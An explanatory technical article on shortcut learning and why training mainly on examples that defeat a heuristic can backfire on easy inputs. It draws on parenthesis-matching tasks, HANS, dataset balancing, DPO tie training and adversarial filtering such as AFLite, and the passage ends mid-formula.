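# Training on hard examples to teach the intended rule, and why it can fail on easier inputs

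## Shortcuts, intended rules and three meanings of "hard"

A neural network learns a task from examples, each of which pairs an input with a correct answer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower its loss, a score that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct answers. This procedure doesn't specify the rule the designers intend. If a cruder rule gives the same answers on nearly all the examples, the network can reach a low loss by learning that rule, then give wrong answers on inputs where the two rules differ. One remedy is to find hard examples, those on which the cruder rule fails, and train only or mainly on them. This has worked in some experiments, but in others the network did worse on ordinary or easy inputs.

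*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. "Heuristic" means the same thing here. The intended rule is the one the designers want, and it works in both settings. The paper's toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Location, shape and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all sorted the training pictures correctly. Nothing in the data favoured shape, though people expect the network to use it because they classify by shape themselves.

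Machine-learning researchers call this condition underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in fields including medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and genomics, where models with matching scores behaved very differently in use.

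### Two rules for parentheses

The cleanest example comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. A network reads a string of parentheses and answers true or false. Write o(j) for the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, c(j) for the number of closing ones, and n for the length of the string. Two rules compete:

- Equal-Count answers true when o(n) = c(n).
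- Nested answers true when o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) draw each string as a path that steps up at `(` and down at `)`. Equal-Count checks only that the path ends at the height where it began. Nested also requires that the path never dip below that height. Both rules accept `(()())`, but only Equal-Count accepts `())(`, whose path runs through heights 1, 0, −1 and 0. Here, Nested is the intended rule and Equal-Count is the heuristic. Every nested string has equal counts, so the heuristic can err only by accepting strings that Nested rejects.

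Li and colleagues built a training set of a million strings and left out every string on which the rules disagree. Half the strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. A network can get all of them right with either rule, so another million strings of the same kind would not help separate the two.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

In real data, the heuristic fails on a few examples. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using a lexical overlap heuristic, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

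The heuristic correctly predicts "entailment" for the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer". It also predicts "entailment" for the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", which is wrong.

The standard training corpus, MNLI, gives a model little reason to drop the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, out of 392,702. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could fit them by learning a second crude rule about negation. At most 128 pairs would then require it to drop the heuristic.

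To find out which rule models had learned, the same team built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers the overlap heuristic and two narrower versions, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that form a complete grammatical unit of it. For each heuristic, the team wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from every template, 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that made all the sentences plausible, so that a model couldn't pick out the false hypotheses by their oddness. A model that follows the heuristics should score near 100% on the half of HANS where they succeed and near zero on the half where they fail.

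That is roughly what happened. All four models tested were nearly perfect where the heuristics work, but mostly scored below 10% where they fail, even though random guessing would score 50%. One of the four was BERT, a pretrained language model that led the field at the time. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. The result still held in *UNMASK* (2026), where BERT with ordinary training averaged under 10% on each of the three groups of pairs that defy the heuristics.

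It is less clear how much a low HANS score proves. In a conference talk, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) compared HANS with high-overlap pairs drawn from MNLI. BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs. Hand-built test items tend to contain unfamiliar constructions, so a model may fail on them because it relies on overlap or because it cannot yet use the grammar that determines the answer. McCoy and colleagues reduced this problem by using only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction, but this does not rule out rare sentence types. HANS is good evidence that the models' behavior matches the heuristic on those sentences, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else.

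### Why the simpler rule tends to win

When several rules fit the training data, networks tend to learn simple ones, and this preference can be extreme. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part alone was enough, or almost enough, to predict the label. All the models reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although a network given only the photographs could reach 95.4%.

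Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of the preference that yields a formula. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the answers in a dataset of N examples, a sender could first describe a rule p, at a cost of L(p) bits, and then correct the rule's predictions, at an average cost of d(p) extra bits per example. The total is

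L(p) + N · d(p),

and their idealised learner picks the rule with the smallest total. The heuristic h is cheap to describe but needs corrections. The intended rule r costs more to describe and needs fewer. It follows that r wins only when

N > (L(r) − L(h)) / (d(h) − d(r)).

As an invented example, suppose the intended rule never errs and takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the heuristic. If the heuristic is right on 95% of examples and gives its own answer a probability of 95%, corrections take about 0.29 bits per example, and the intended rule gives the shorter total description after around 3,500 examples. If both figures are 99.9%, that takes around 88,000 examples. On the parenthesis data of Li and colleagues, neither rule needs corrections, so the denominator is zero and the rule with the shorter description is preferred however large the dataset.

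Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of coloured digits and found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. They also point out that more data helps only up to a point, because with enough of it a learner can go past the intended rule to something more complicated that exploits quirks of the training environment.

"Simple" here means simple for a particular network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning how readily the network can extract it from the input. When two features are equally predictive, networks built from ReLU units, which are very common, favour the more available one. A convolutional network would not have learned the corner shortcut with the stars and moons, because its design makes location hard to use. The ranking of rules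 isn't fixed even for parentheses. Li and colleagues found that the favoured rule depended on the network's depth and on weight decay, a penalty on large internal values.

Large language models have the same problem in a less clear-cut form. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces some odd behaviours to accidental patterns in the data used in the last stages of training, such as a link between a request's format and the type of task.

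### The hope behind the method

He describes the idea as "learn from examples where the heuristic fails". The heuristic survives ordinary training because it is seldom wrong. If it is wrong on every example, its loss rises sharply. In the invented case above, a heuristic that still gives 95% probability to its own answer would have a loss of about 4.3 bits per example, and the intended rule would overtake it after about 230 examples instead of 3,500. If the heuristic fails on every training example, the reasoning goes, only the intended rule should fit.

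The original heuristic certainly no longer fits, but it is doubtful that only the intended rule does. Ruling out one rule leaves every other rule that agrees with the remaining examples, and some of those may be easier to learn than the intended one. The argument also assumes that the designers can tell which examples defeat the heuristic, which is a problem because "hard" has more than one meaning.

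### Three meanings of "hard"

An example can be hard because the heuristic gives the wrong answer on it while the intended rule gives the right one. The hope that training on hard examples will teach the intended rule depends only on this heuristic-defying sense of "hard". In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) reduce the influence of training images that a deliberately weak network can master. They say their concern is whether simple means suffice for an item, regardless of how difficult it is in other ways.

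An example can also be hard because the model in training has a high loss on it. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) measures this by averaging the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer over passes through the data. Examples are "hard-to-learn" if this probability is low on average and varies little between passes. The measure depends on the model as well as the example, so a different network may give a different list.

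In the everyday sense, a problem is hard if it takes many steps. For a set of school arithmetic problems, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) counts two or three steps of reasoning as easy and six to eleven as hard. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) replaces the human count with the shortest stretch of reasoning from which a given model reaches the right answer, so this sense, too, can depend on the model.

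One example of each is enough to pull the three apart.

The string `)(` is heuristic-defying because Equal-Count wrongly accepts it. Yet rejecting it takes almost no work, since a nested string cannot open with a closing parenthesis. The loss on this string is high if the network has learned Equal-Count and close to zero if it has learned Nested. Similarly, models get the non-entailed HANS pairs wrong, but people find these pairs no harder than the entailed ones. Crowdworkers scored 77% on the non-entailed pairs and 75% on the entailed ones.

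An example can have high loss without being hard in the other two senses. Swayamdipta and colleagues found one in WinoGrande, a dataset of commonsense puzzles. It contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting and asks which of them was careless. The correct answer is Cynthia, but the dataset's label is Amy. The model's loss stays high because the label is wrong, even though the puzzle needs only one short inference and even a crude association between "sloppy" and "careless" gets it right.

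It is just as easy to construct an example that takes many steps but isn't hard in the other two senses. For a properly nested string of forty symbols, the intended rule requires checking a running count at forty positions, but the heuristic also gives the right answer, and a network that follows either rule will have a low loss. Training on such strings, however long, won't train a network out of using the heuristic.

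The bad labels matter most in practice, because a selection procedure uses the label and has no access to the intended rule. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples are often labelling errors. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the examples a weak model gets confidently wrong fall in the same hard-to-learn region, so a search for examples that defy a heuristic will also pick up mislabelled ones. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) treats mislabelled examples, outliers and atypical cases as separate kinds of hardness for much the same reason.

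The meanings of "hard" also differ when measured on real questions. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of hardness, including school grade, number of reasoning steps and a loss-based score. Model accuracy fell as each measure rose, so each reflects some kind of difficulty, but the correlations between them were fairly low. None of the seven measures whether a known shortcut gives the wrong answer.

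### How an easy input becomes out-of-distribution

A test input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Swayamdipta and colleagues use a practical version in which a test set is in-distribution if it is a sample of the original dataset, and out-of-distribution if someone collected it independently. Both definitions are relative to a training set, so an input can be common in the world and still be out-of-distribution for a particular model.

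Removing easy examples, meaning those the heuristic already gets right, has this effect. Suppose they make up 95% of the original data and the designers delete them all. Each remaining kind of input becomes twenty times as frequent in training, and each easy kind has probability zero. If the designers then deploy the model on ordinary inputs, 95% of those inputs will be outside its training distribution. Adversarial filtering deliberately shifts a dataset in this way by deleting the examples that a weak model predicts correctly.

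In the parentheses task, the training set of Li and colleagues leaves out strings like `())(`, on which the heuristic fails. Training only on those strings reverses this, so `(()())` becomes the unfamiliar input.

He describes a milder case with sentence pairs. The training set contained only high-overlap pairs, in equal numbers for each label, so overlap no longer predicted the answer. Low-overlap pairs were therefore out-of-distribution, and the model performed worse on them than on the pairs it had trained on. According to He, the evidence that settles a low-overlap pair is often of a kind that high-overlap pairs rarely contain.

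A network can still answer an out-of-distribution input correctly. If it has learned Nested, it will accept `(()())` without having trained on a string like it, because the rule covers that string. But if it has learned a different rule that happens to fit the hard strings, it may get easy ones wrong, and the training loss won't reveal the errors because it is computed only on hard strings. Some designers keep a few easy examples to reduce this risk. The filter in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), which was built for test sets, keeps a random 10% of the easy items, partly to stay closer to the original distribution.

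## What selecting a heuristic's failures does to the training data

Suppose a task has two labels, 0 and 1, and a heuristic h predicts one of them for every input x. If the designers delete every example that h gets right, the correct label for each remaining example is the one h did not predict, 1 − h(x). A network can therefore get every remaining example right by giving the opposite of h's prediction.

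Take 10,000 correctly labelled examples and a heuristic that is right on 9,000 of them. The filter leaves 1,000, and three rules score as follows:

| Rule | 1,000 kept examples | 9,000 deleted easy examples | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heuristic, h | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Reversed heuristic, 1 − h | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The intended rule and the reversed heuristic give different answers only on the easy examples, which the designers have removed. Training accuracy therefore can't show which of the two a model has learned, and neither can accuracy on a held-out test set filtered the same way.

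Many heuristics err in only one direction, so selecting their failures can remove a label from the training data. Equal-Count's only errors are accepting strings it should reject, so every string it gets wrong has the label "false". A network can fit a training set of such strings by answering "false" whatever the input. Likewise, none of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic has the label "entailment", so a model trained on those alone could fit them without ever giving that answer.

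### When a network would prefer the reversal

On the 1,000 kept examples, neither the intended rule nor the reversed heuristic, 1 − h, needs corrections, so under the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the one with the shorter description wins. The reversed heuristic takes barely more bits to describe than h, since it adds only one instruction (give the other label). It therefore wins if h was clearly simpler than the intended rule, which was usually the case, because otherwise the network would have been unlikely to learn h from the original data. In the invented case of the previous section, about 230 failures were enough for the intended rule to overtake h, but no number of failures is enough for it to overtake 1 − h.

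This prediction applies to a network trained from scratch on only the failures. A pretrained network may already represent the intended rule in a form that training can easily pick up, which would make that rule the simpler one for it to learn. The heuristic may also be complicated. If "h" is the output of a weak model whose mistakes follow no short rule, a network could reverse it only by reproducing those mistakes, and the intended rule may well be easier to learn.

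The reversal also becomes less attractive if some easy examples stay in the training set, because it gets every one of them wrong.

### A mixture in which the heuristic is uninformative

How many easy examples should stay? If h has accuracy a, its errors make up a share 1 − a of the data and its successes a share a. Keeping all the errors and a fraction f of the successes makes h right exactly half the time when f · a = 1 − a, so

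f = (1 − a) / a.

If the heuristic h is right on 90% of examples (a = 0.9), the designers keep one in nine of its successes (f = 1/9). From 10,000 examples, they keep all 1,000 failures and 1,000 of the 9,000 successes, so h and its reversal both score 50% on the examples kept.

Even if h scores 50% overall on the remaining examples, its predictions can still give some information about the label. Suppose h answers "1" on half the original examples and is right on 95% of those, and answers "0" on the other half and is right on 85%. Its accuracy is still 90%. But if the designers keep all of h's failures and one in nine of its successes, 64% of the remaining examples have the label 1, and the label still depends slightly on what h predicts. To remove that dependence, they have to apply the formula separately to each of h's two answers, keeping 1 in 19 of the successes where h answers "1" and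 3 in 17 where it answers "0".

Equal-Count is a one-sided heuristic. It is never wrong when it answers "false", so the formula keeps none of the strings that get that answer. The remaining strings all have equal counts and half of them are nested, which is the same structure as He's training set of high-overlap pairs.

The compression account also shows the drawback of balancing. The next table gives the total number of bits needed to correct the better of h and 1 − h for each of several training sets. The intended rule compresses the data better if its description is longer than the description of the better of h and 1 − h by less than this number of bits.

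| Training set | Examples | Accuracy of the better of h and 1 − h | Bits of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Failures and 100 easy examples | 1,100 | 91% | about 480 |
| Failures and 1,000 easy examples | 2,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 90% | about 4,690 |

Balancing roughly doubles the number of bits the heuristic needs per example, from 0.47 to 1, but the total falls because the dataset is much smaller. An ideal compressor would do better with all 10,000 examples, so balancing can be justified only by the ways real networks differ from one. For instance, they train for a limited number of steps and tend to learn easy rules first. Designers can also reweight the data by keeping every example and giving each of the heuristic's successes a weight of one ninth in the loss. Methods such as product of experts aim for a similar effect.

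### More labels, and answers that are not labels

With three labels, a failure of h rules out one answer and leaves two. If those two are equally common, the best rule that uses only h scores 50% on the kept examples, 5% on the original data and 0% on the easy examples. The intended rule therefore has an advantage on the training set, but the advantage shrinks if one of the two remaining labels is much more common than the other. For example, if the correct label is nearly always "neutral" when h wrongly predicts "entailment", a network can learn that substitution and score nearly as well as it would by reversing h in the two-label case.

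The balancing fraction changes too. With k labels, h is uninformative when it is right on one example in k and its errors fall evenly on the other labels. This requires

f = (1 − a) / ((k − 1) · a),

which for three labels and a = 0.9 is 1 in 18, or 500 successes alongside the 1,000 failures. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) builds the same threshold into its definition of a biased dataset, in which an irrelevant attribute accompanies its usual label with a probability of at least 1/C, where C is the number of labels. Keeping only failures pushes that probability to zero, far on the other side of the balanced point.

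Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, tested mixtures of this kind by training BERT to answer questions about a passage. They held the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of heuristic-defying examples from 0 to 1. In SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the passage, one shortcut is to look in the first sentence. BERT scored equally on easy and heuristic-defying examples when 70% of the training examples defied this shortcut. In RACE, which offers four options per question, the scores were equal at 80% for a shortcut based on a telltale word and at 90% for one based on word overlap. The formula for four labels gives 75%, which is close to the first RACE result but well below the second.

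Above those shares of hard examples, scores on the easy examples fell. The total number of examples stayed the same, so a smaller dataset can't explain the drop. BERT may have learned to avoid the answer the shortcut suggests, or it may only have seen too few easy examples. For two other SQuAD shortcuts, matching words and matching the type of answer, BERT did better on the easy examples at almost every share. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the mixture alone can't prevent a network from learning these two shortcuts. But the questions they solve may also be easier in themselves, in which case equal scores are the wrong target.

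When the answer is a whole grid or a text, a complete reversal of the heuristic is no longer possible. A Sudoku puzzle with 50 empty cells has about 5 × 10^47 possible fillings, counting illegal ones, and knowing that a heuristic's filling is wrong rules out only one of them. A partial reversal is still possible if the heuristic concerns a simple property of the answer. If every training passage has its answer outside the first sentence, the rule "never answer from the first sentence" fits all the data, although the network still has to find the answer somewhere else.

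### How selection concentrates label errors

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose instead that a random 2% of the 10,000 labels in the two-label case are wrong. The filter compares h with the recorded label.

- Of the 1,000 heuristic-defying examples, 980 have the right label. It differs from h, so the filter keeps them.
- Of the 9,000 easy examples, 180 have the wrong label. It also differs from h, so the filter keeps those as well.
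- The remaining 20 wrong labels belong to heuristic-defying examples. They agree with h, and the filter deletes them.

This gives 1,160 examples, of which 180, or 15.5%, have wrong labels. If e is the original error rate, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

a · e / (a · e + (1 − a) · (1 − e)).

The share of mislabeled examples rises with the heuristic's accuracy and reaches one half when labels are wrong as often as the heuristic is (e = 1 − a). If the heuristic were 99% accurate and the same 2% of labels were bad, two thirds of the "hard" examples would be mislabeled.

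These errors also favour the reversed heuristic over the intended rule. The filter keeps only examples whose recorded label differs from h, so the reversed heuristic fits all 1,160, while the intended rule fits 980, or 84.5%. In compression terms, the intended rule needs about 0.62 bits of correction per example and the reversal needs none, so collecting more data with the same filter increases the reversal's advantage. Adding an equal number of apparent successes lowers the share of wrong labels to about 8% of the combined set.

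Examples that contradict a shortcut are hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones by how a network learns them. *Learning from Failure* (2020) tracked the loss on examples that contradict a shortcut that is easier to learn than the task. This loss rose at first and started to fall only once the loss on the other examples was near zero. The paper compares this to the way networks fit wrong labels late in training.

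Real label errors are not always random. If annotators rely on the same shortcut as h, their mistakes agree with h and the filter removes them, so the 15.5% is too high.

### Surviving shortcuts and missing guidance

Even if a network does not learn the reversal, training on failures can go wrong in two other ways. First, a second heuristic can survive the selection, as the negation pattern in MNLI would. Selecting h's failures can even make such a pattern more common. If it occurs in 100 of the 10,000 examples and all 100 are failures of h, its share of the data rises from 1% to 10%.

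Even a rare pattern in the training data can affect how a model classifies inputs. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with certain actors' names tied to one of the two labels. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the model misclassified every test review that paired the name with the opposite label. The effect was still significant when the names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews.

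Designers can look for the second heuristic and remove it too, but then there may be a third. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that recognises fish by the fishermen holding them. Adding photographs of fish in water stops that shortcut from working, but the model may then rely on the water. The book suggests continuing until the remaining shortcuts are more complicated than the task, but warns that this does not guarantee an unbiased model.

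The other risk is that the training data no longer constrain what the network does on easy inputs. There are 2^9,000 ways to assign two labels to the 9,000 deleted examples, and all of them are compatible with a perfect score on the 1,000 that remain. Only one matches the intended rule, and whether the network learns it depends on the network's inductive biases. This can happen with any type of answer, and it is a plausible reason why networks trained on extreme Sudoku fail on nearly finished grids.

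With two balanced labels, the pattern of errors can help identify which failure occurred. Accuracy far below 50% on easy examples suggests reversal, since a network that merely lacked guidance on them would be unlikely to be wrong so consistently. If a second heuristic is responsible, the errors should track the cue it uses.

### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) question the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They use "balancing" to mean adding or removing examples until simple features no longer predict the label. They argue that balancing too little leaves spurious correlations in the data (ones a model can exploit but that do not hold in general), while balancing too much removes the signal the model should learn.

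Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs. It would then call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and could only guess at "good" on its own. Removing this shortcut requires balancing pairs of words, and the same problem then arises with longer phrases.

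Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, to show that balancing can go too far. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the two together determine it. If the dataset's designers also balance pairs of inputs, every pair appears equally often with both outputs, and there is nothing left to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest text leaves no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the signal.

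One reply is that the upper extreme is hard to reach by selection. The paper balances the pairs in XOR by adding the same inputs with the opposite, incorrect outputs. Selecting from correctly labelled XOR examples could not balance the pairs unless it removed every example. This reply is weaker for language, where the right answer often depends on context that the text leaves out. For example, the name of the US president depends on the year, so one dataset can contain different correct answers to the same question.

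A second reply is that designers can usually leave some spurious correlations in the data, as long as the intended rule is easier for the network to learn than the shortcuts that remain. Balancing one known heuristic may be enough to achieve this. The two authors concede that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, but they argue against the hope of removing them all.

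They also doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable. People usually like receiving gifts, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Balancing away this default would train a model to ignore useful knowledge. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would rather a model did not use as defaults. For other cases, they recommend training on richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and letting models abstain when the input does not settle the answer. This is a good argument against treating every correlation as a shortcut, but designers can still target a heuristic they have examined and rejected.

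Deleting all of h's successes in a single pass does not produce the balanced dataset they expect from adversarial filtering with ever stronger models, because the label remains perfectly predictable from h by reversing its prediction. Filtering comes closer to balance if the weak model trains again on the remaining examples, as in AFLite, because it can then learn the reversed heuristic, and the examples that fit it can be removed.

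### Training on pairs of equal value

A related 2026 proposal adds examples instead of removing them. It concerns preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. A standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the other.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones such as length, which only correlate with quality in the training data. Write C and S for the amounts by which the better response exceeds the other on one causal and one spurious feature, and E for an average over all training pairs. With just these two features, their formula for the weight that training adds to the spurious one reduces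 to

w = (2/β) · (E[C²] · E[S] − E[CS] · E[C]) / (E[C²] · E[S²] − E[CS]²),

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The weight has two sources. The better responses may be longer on average, so that E[S] is not zero, or differences in length may go along with differences in quality, so that E[CS] is not zero. The number of training pairs does not appear in the formula, which describes the limit of unlimited data. More pairs from the same source only bring the model closer to this weight. If length stops tracking quality after deployment, the resulting error remains.

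The result depends on several assumptions:

- Changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences.
- The model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features.
- The differences between scores, multiplied by β, stay well below 1, so that a linear approximation to the training gradient holds.
- The two terms in the numerator do not cancel exactly.

The first assumption makes exact cancellation less of a coincidence than the paper treats it as. If preferences depend only on C, and the average of S for a given C is a constant k times C, then E[S] = k · E[C] and E[CS] = k · E[C²]. The numerator is then zero, so the spurious feature gets no weight, however strongly it correlates with quality. Correlated features drawn from a normal distribution, a common choice in simulations, behave this way. In some of the paper's simulations, the labels depended directly on the spurious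 features, which violates the first assumption. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post by three of the paper's authors (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), suggests that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value, which is a stronger claim than the theorem's.

The problem can still arise in practice despite this objection, because the first step of training moves the spurious weight in proportion to E[S], whether or not the terms would cancel later. Training that stops early can therefore leave some of that weight in place. The problem also appeared in experiments with models that violate the linear assumption. A small neural network scored about 25% when Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlation, and more data did not help. A language model trained to choose between hotels fell from 92% to 64%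 under the same reversal.

Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and marks one of each pair as better at random. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, multiplied by β. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The loss on a tie is lowest at m = 0, where the model favors neither response. Since the responses differ only in spurious features, training moves the model toward this point by reducing the weight it gives those features. On a heuristic-defying pair, in which the better response is the shorter one, the loss keeps falling as the weight on length becomes more negative. A training set made up of such pairs can therefore teach a preference for short answers, while ties don't tend to push the weight past zero.

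The paper proves that ties shrink the spurious weights under one further condition: adding them must not amplify the terms that produce those weights. In a simplified case where ties make up a quarter of the data and vary five times as much in their spurious features as ordinary pairs, the weights fall to at most 37.5% of their former size. In the hotel test, ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed and left ordinary accuracy at 92%. The hotels were synthetic, and the causal and spurious features were known in advance.

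Some ties help much more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent, and that some ties increase the model's reliance on spurious features because the other weights readjust in response. On a similar hotel task, choosing the 500 ties on which the model was least indifferent gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random.

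Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, look for near-ties in existing data. They train a model to prefer reference answers to its own, but many of its own answers are factually correct and differ only in style. They reverse the preference on these stylistic pairs and give each a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With two factual pairs and three stylistic ones, the weight is 2/3, so the three reversed pairs cancel the pressure towards the reference style from the two factual ones. This is the balancing fraction again, with 1 − p in place of a. The cancellation holds only for the average gradient at the start of training, and it assumes the same difference in style in every pair. In their experiments, the corrected version improved accuracy and standard DPO did not.

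Both methods need a judge to recognise when two responses are equally good, but the judge may share the model's shortcut. If the judge favours long answers, some of the pairs it calls equal will consist of a long, slightly worse answer and a short, slightly better one. A model that learns to rate those answers equally has learned to treat length as a substitute for quality.

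## Filtering out the examples a weak model can predict

Unlike balancing and tie training, adversarial filtering does not require designers to know which shortcut they want to remove, because the weak model that picks the examples to delete can learn whatever cues it finds. Researchers first used the method to build harder tests. Results on whether networks learn a better rule from the remaining examples have varied with the task and the choice of comparison.

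### From SWAG to WinoGrande

The method began with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption, the start of the next caption and four possible endings. A language model generated the wrong endings. Machine-written text has a recognisable style, so a classifier might pick out the real ending without understanding the scene. To prevent this, the team generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. They trained a group of simple style classifiers on 80% of the questions. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily identified with candidates the classifiers rated more likely to be real. After many rounds with new splits, the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from about 60% to near chance.

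People answered 88% of the questions correctly and the best models of the time under 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that much of this success came from stylistic cues. BERT still scored 74.8% without the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. The original classifiers had been too weak to detect the cues BERT was using. The team repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier and a better text generator. On the new dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%.

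The same paper includes an early test of whether a model trained on hard questions can answer easier ones. BERT trained on HellaSwag, the harder dataset, scored 15 points lower on SWAG than BERT trained on SWAG itself. Some of that gap is due to subject matter, because SWAG includes film captions and HellaSwag doesn't.

AFLite, the version that matters most for training, deletes whole examples, whereas SWAG and HellaSwag keep the questions and replace wrong answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced AFLite in *WinoGrande* (2019) to filter commonsense puzzles. Crowdworkers had written the puzzles as twins, two nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes the answer. AFLite cut about 47,000 puzzles to 12,282. It scores each puzzle separately, so it often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining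 puzzles have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. Either way, the filter undid some of the balance the twins had provided.

RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 79.1% on the filtered puzzles, compared with 94% for people. Later systems closed most of that gap. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4.

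### How AFLite works

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave the algorithm a theoretical basis and tested it on several datasets. The main one was SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The steps are below, with the SNLI settings in brackets.

1. Train a large model on a small sample of the data (10%) and set that sample aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining example x into a fixed list of numbers, Φ(x).
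2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of t examples (50,000) and a held-out part.
3. On the training part, fit a linear classifier, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in Φ(x). Record its predictions for the held-out part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits, m times in all (64).
5. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that match its label.
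6. Delete the k examples with the highest scores (10,000), skipping any that score below a threshold τ (0.75).
7. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size n.

For instance, if an example lands in the held-out part of 58 splits and the classifiers get it right in 50 of them, its score is 50/58, or 0.86. That meets the threshold, so the filter deletes the example if its score is among the 10,000 highest. The filter takes about 40 rounds to cut the full SNLI training data to 92,000 pairs, the smallest version that Le Bras and colleagues made.

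The weak model is stronger than it sounds because, although it is only a linear classifier, its inputs come from a large pretrained network (RoBERTa, for SNLI) that has already been trained on the task using the sample. A high score therefore means that a strong network could get the example right after modest training. This may be because the example contains a shortcut or because the intended rule is easy to apply to it. AFLite doesn't distinguish between these cases.

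The formal objective has the same limitation. Write S for the set of examples that the filter keeps, T for a random held-out part of it, and S ∖ T for the rest. Le Bras and colleagues define the bias of S as

R(S) = E_T [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S ∖ T],

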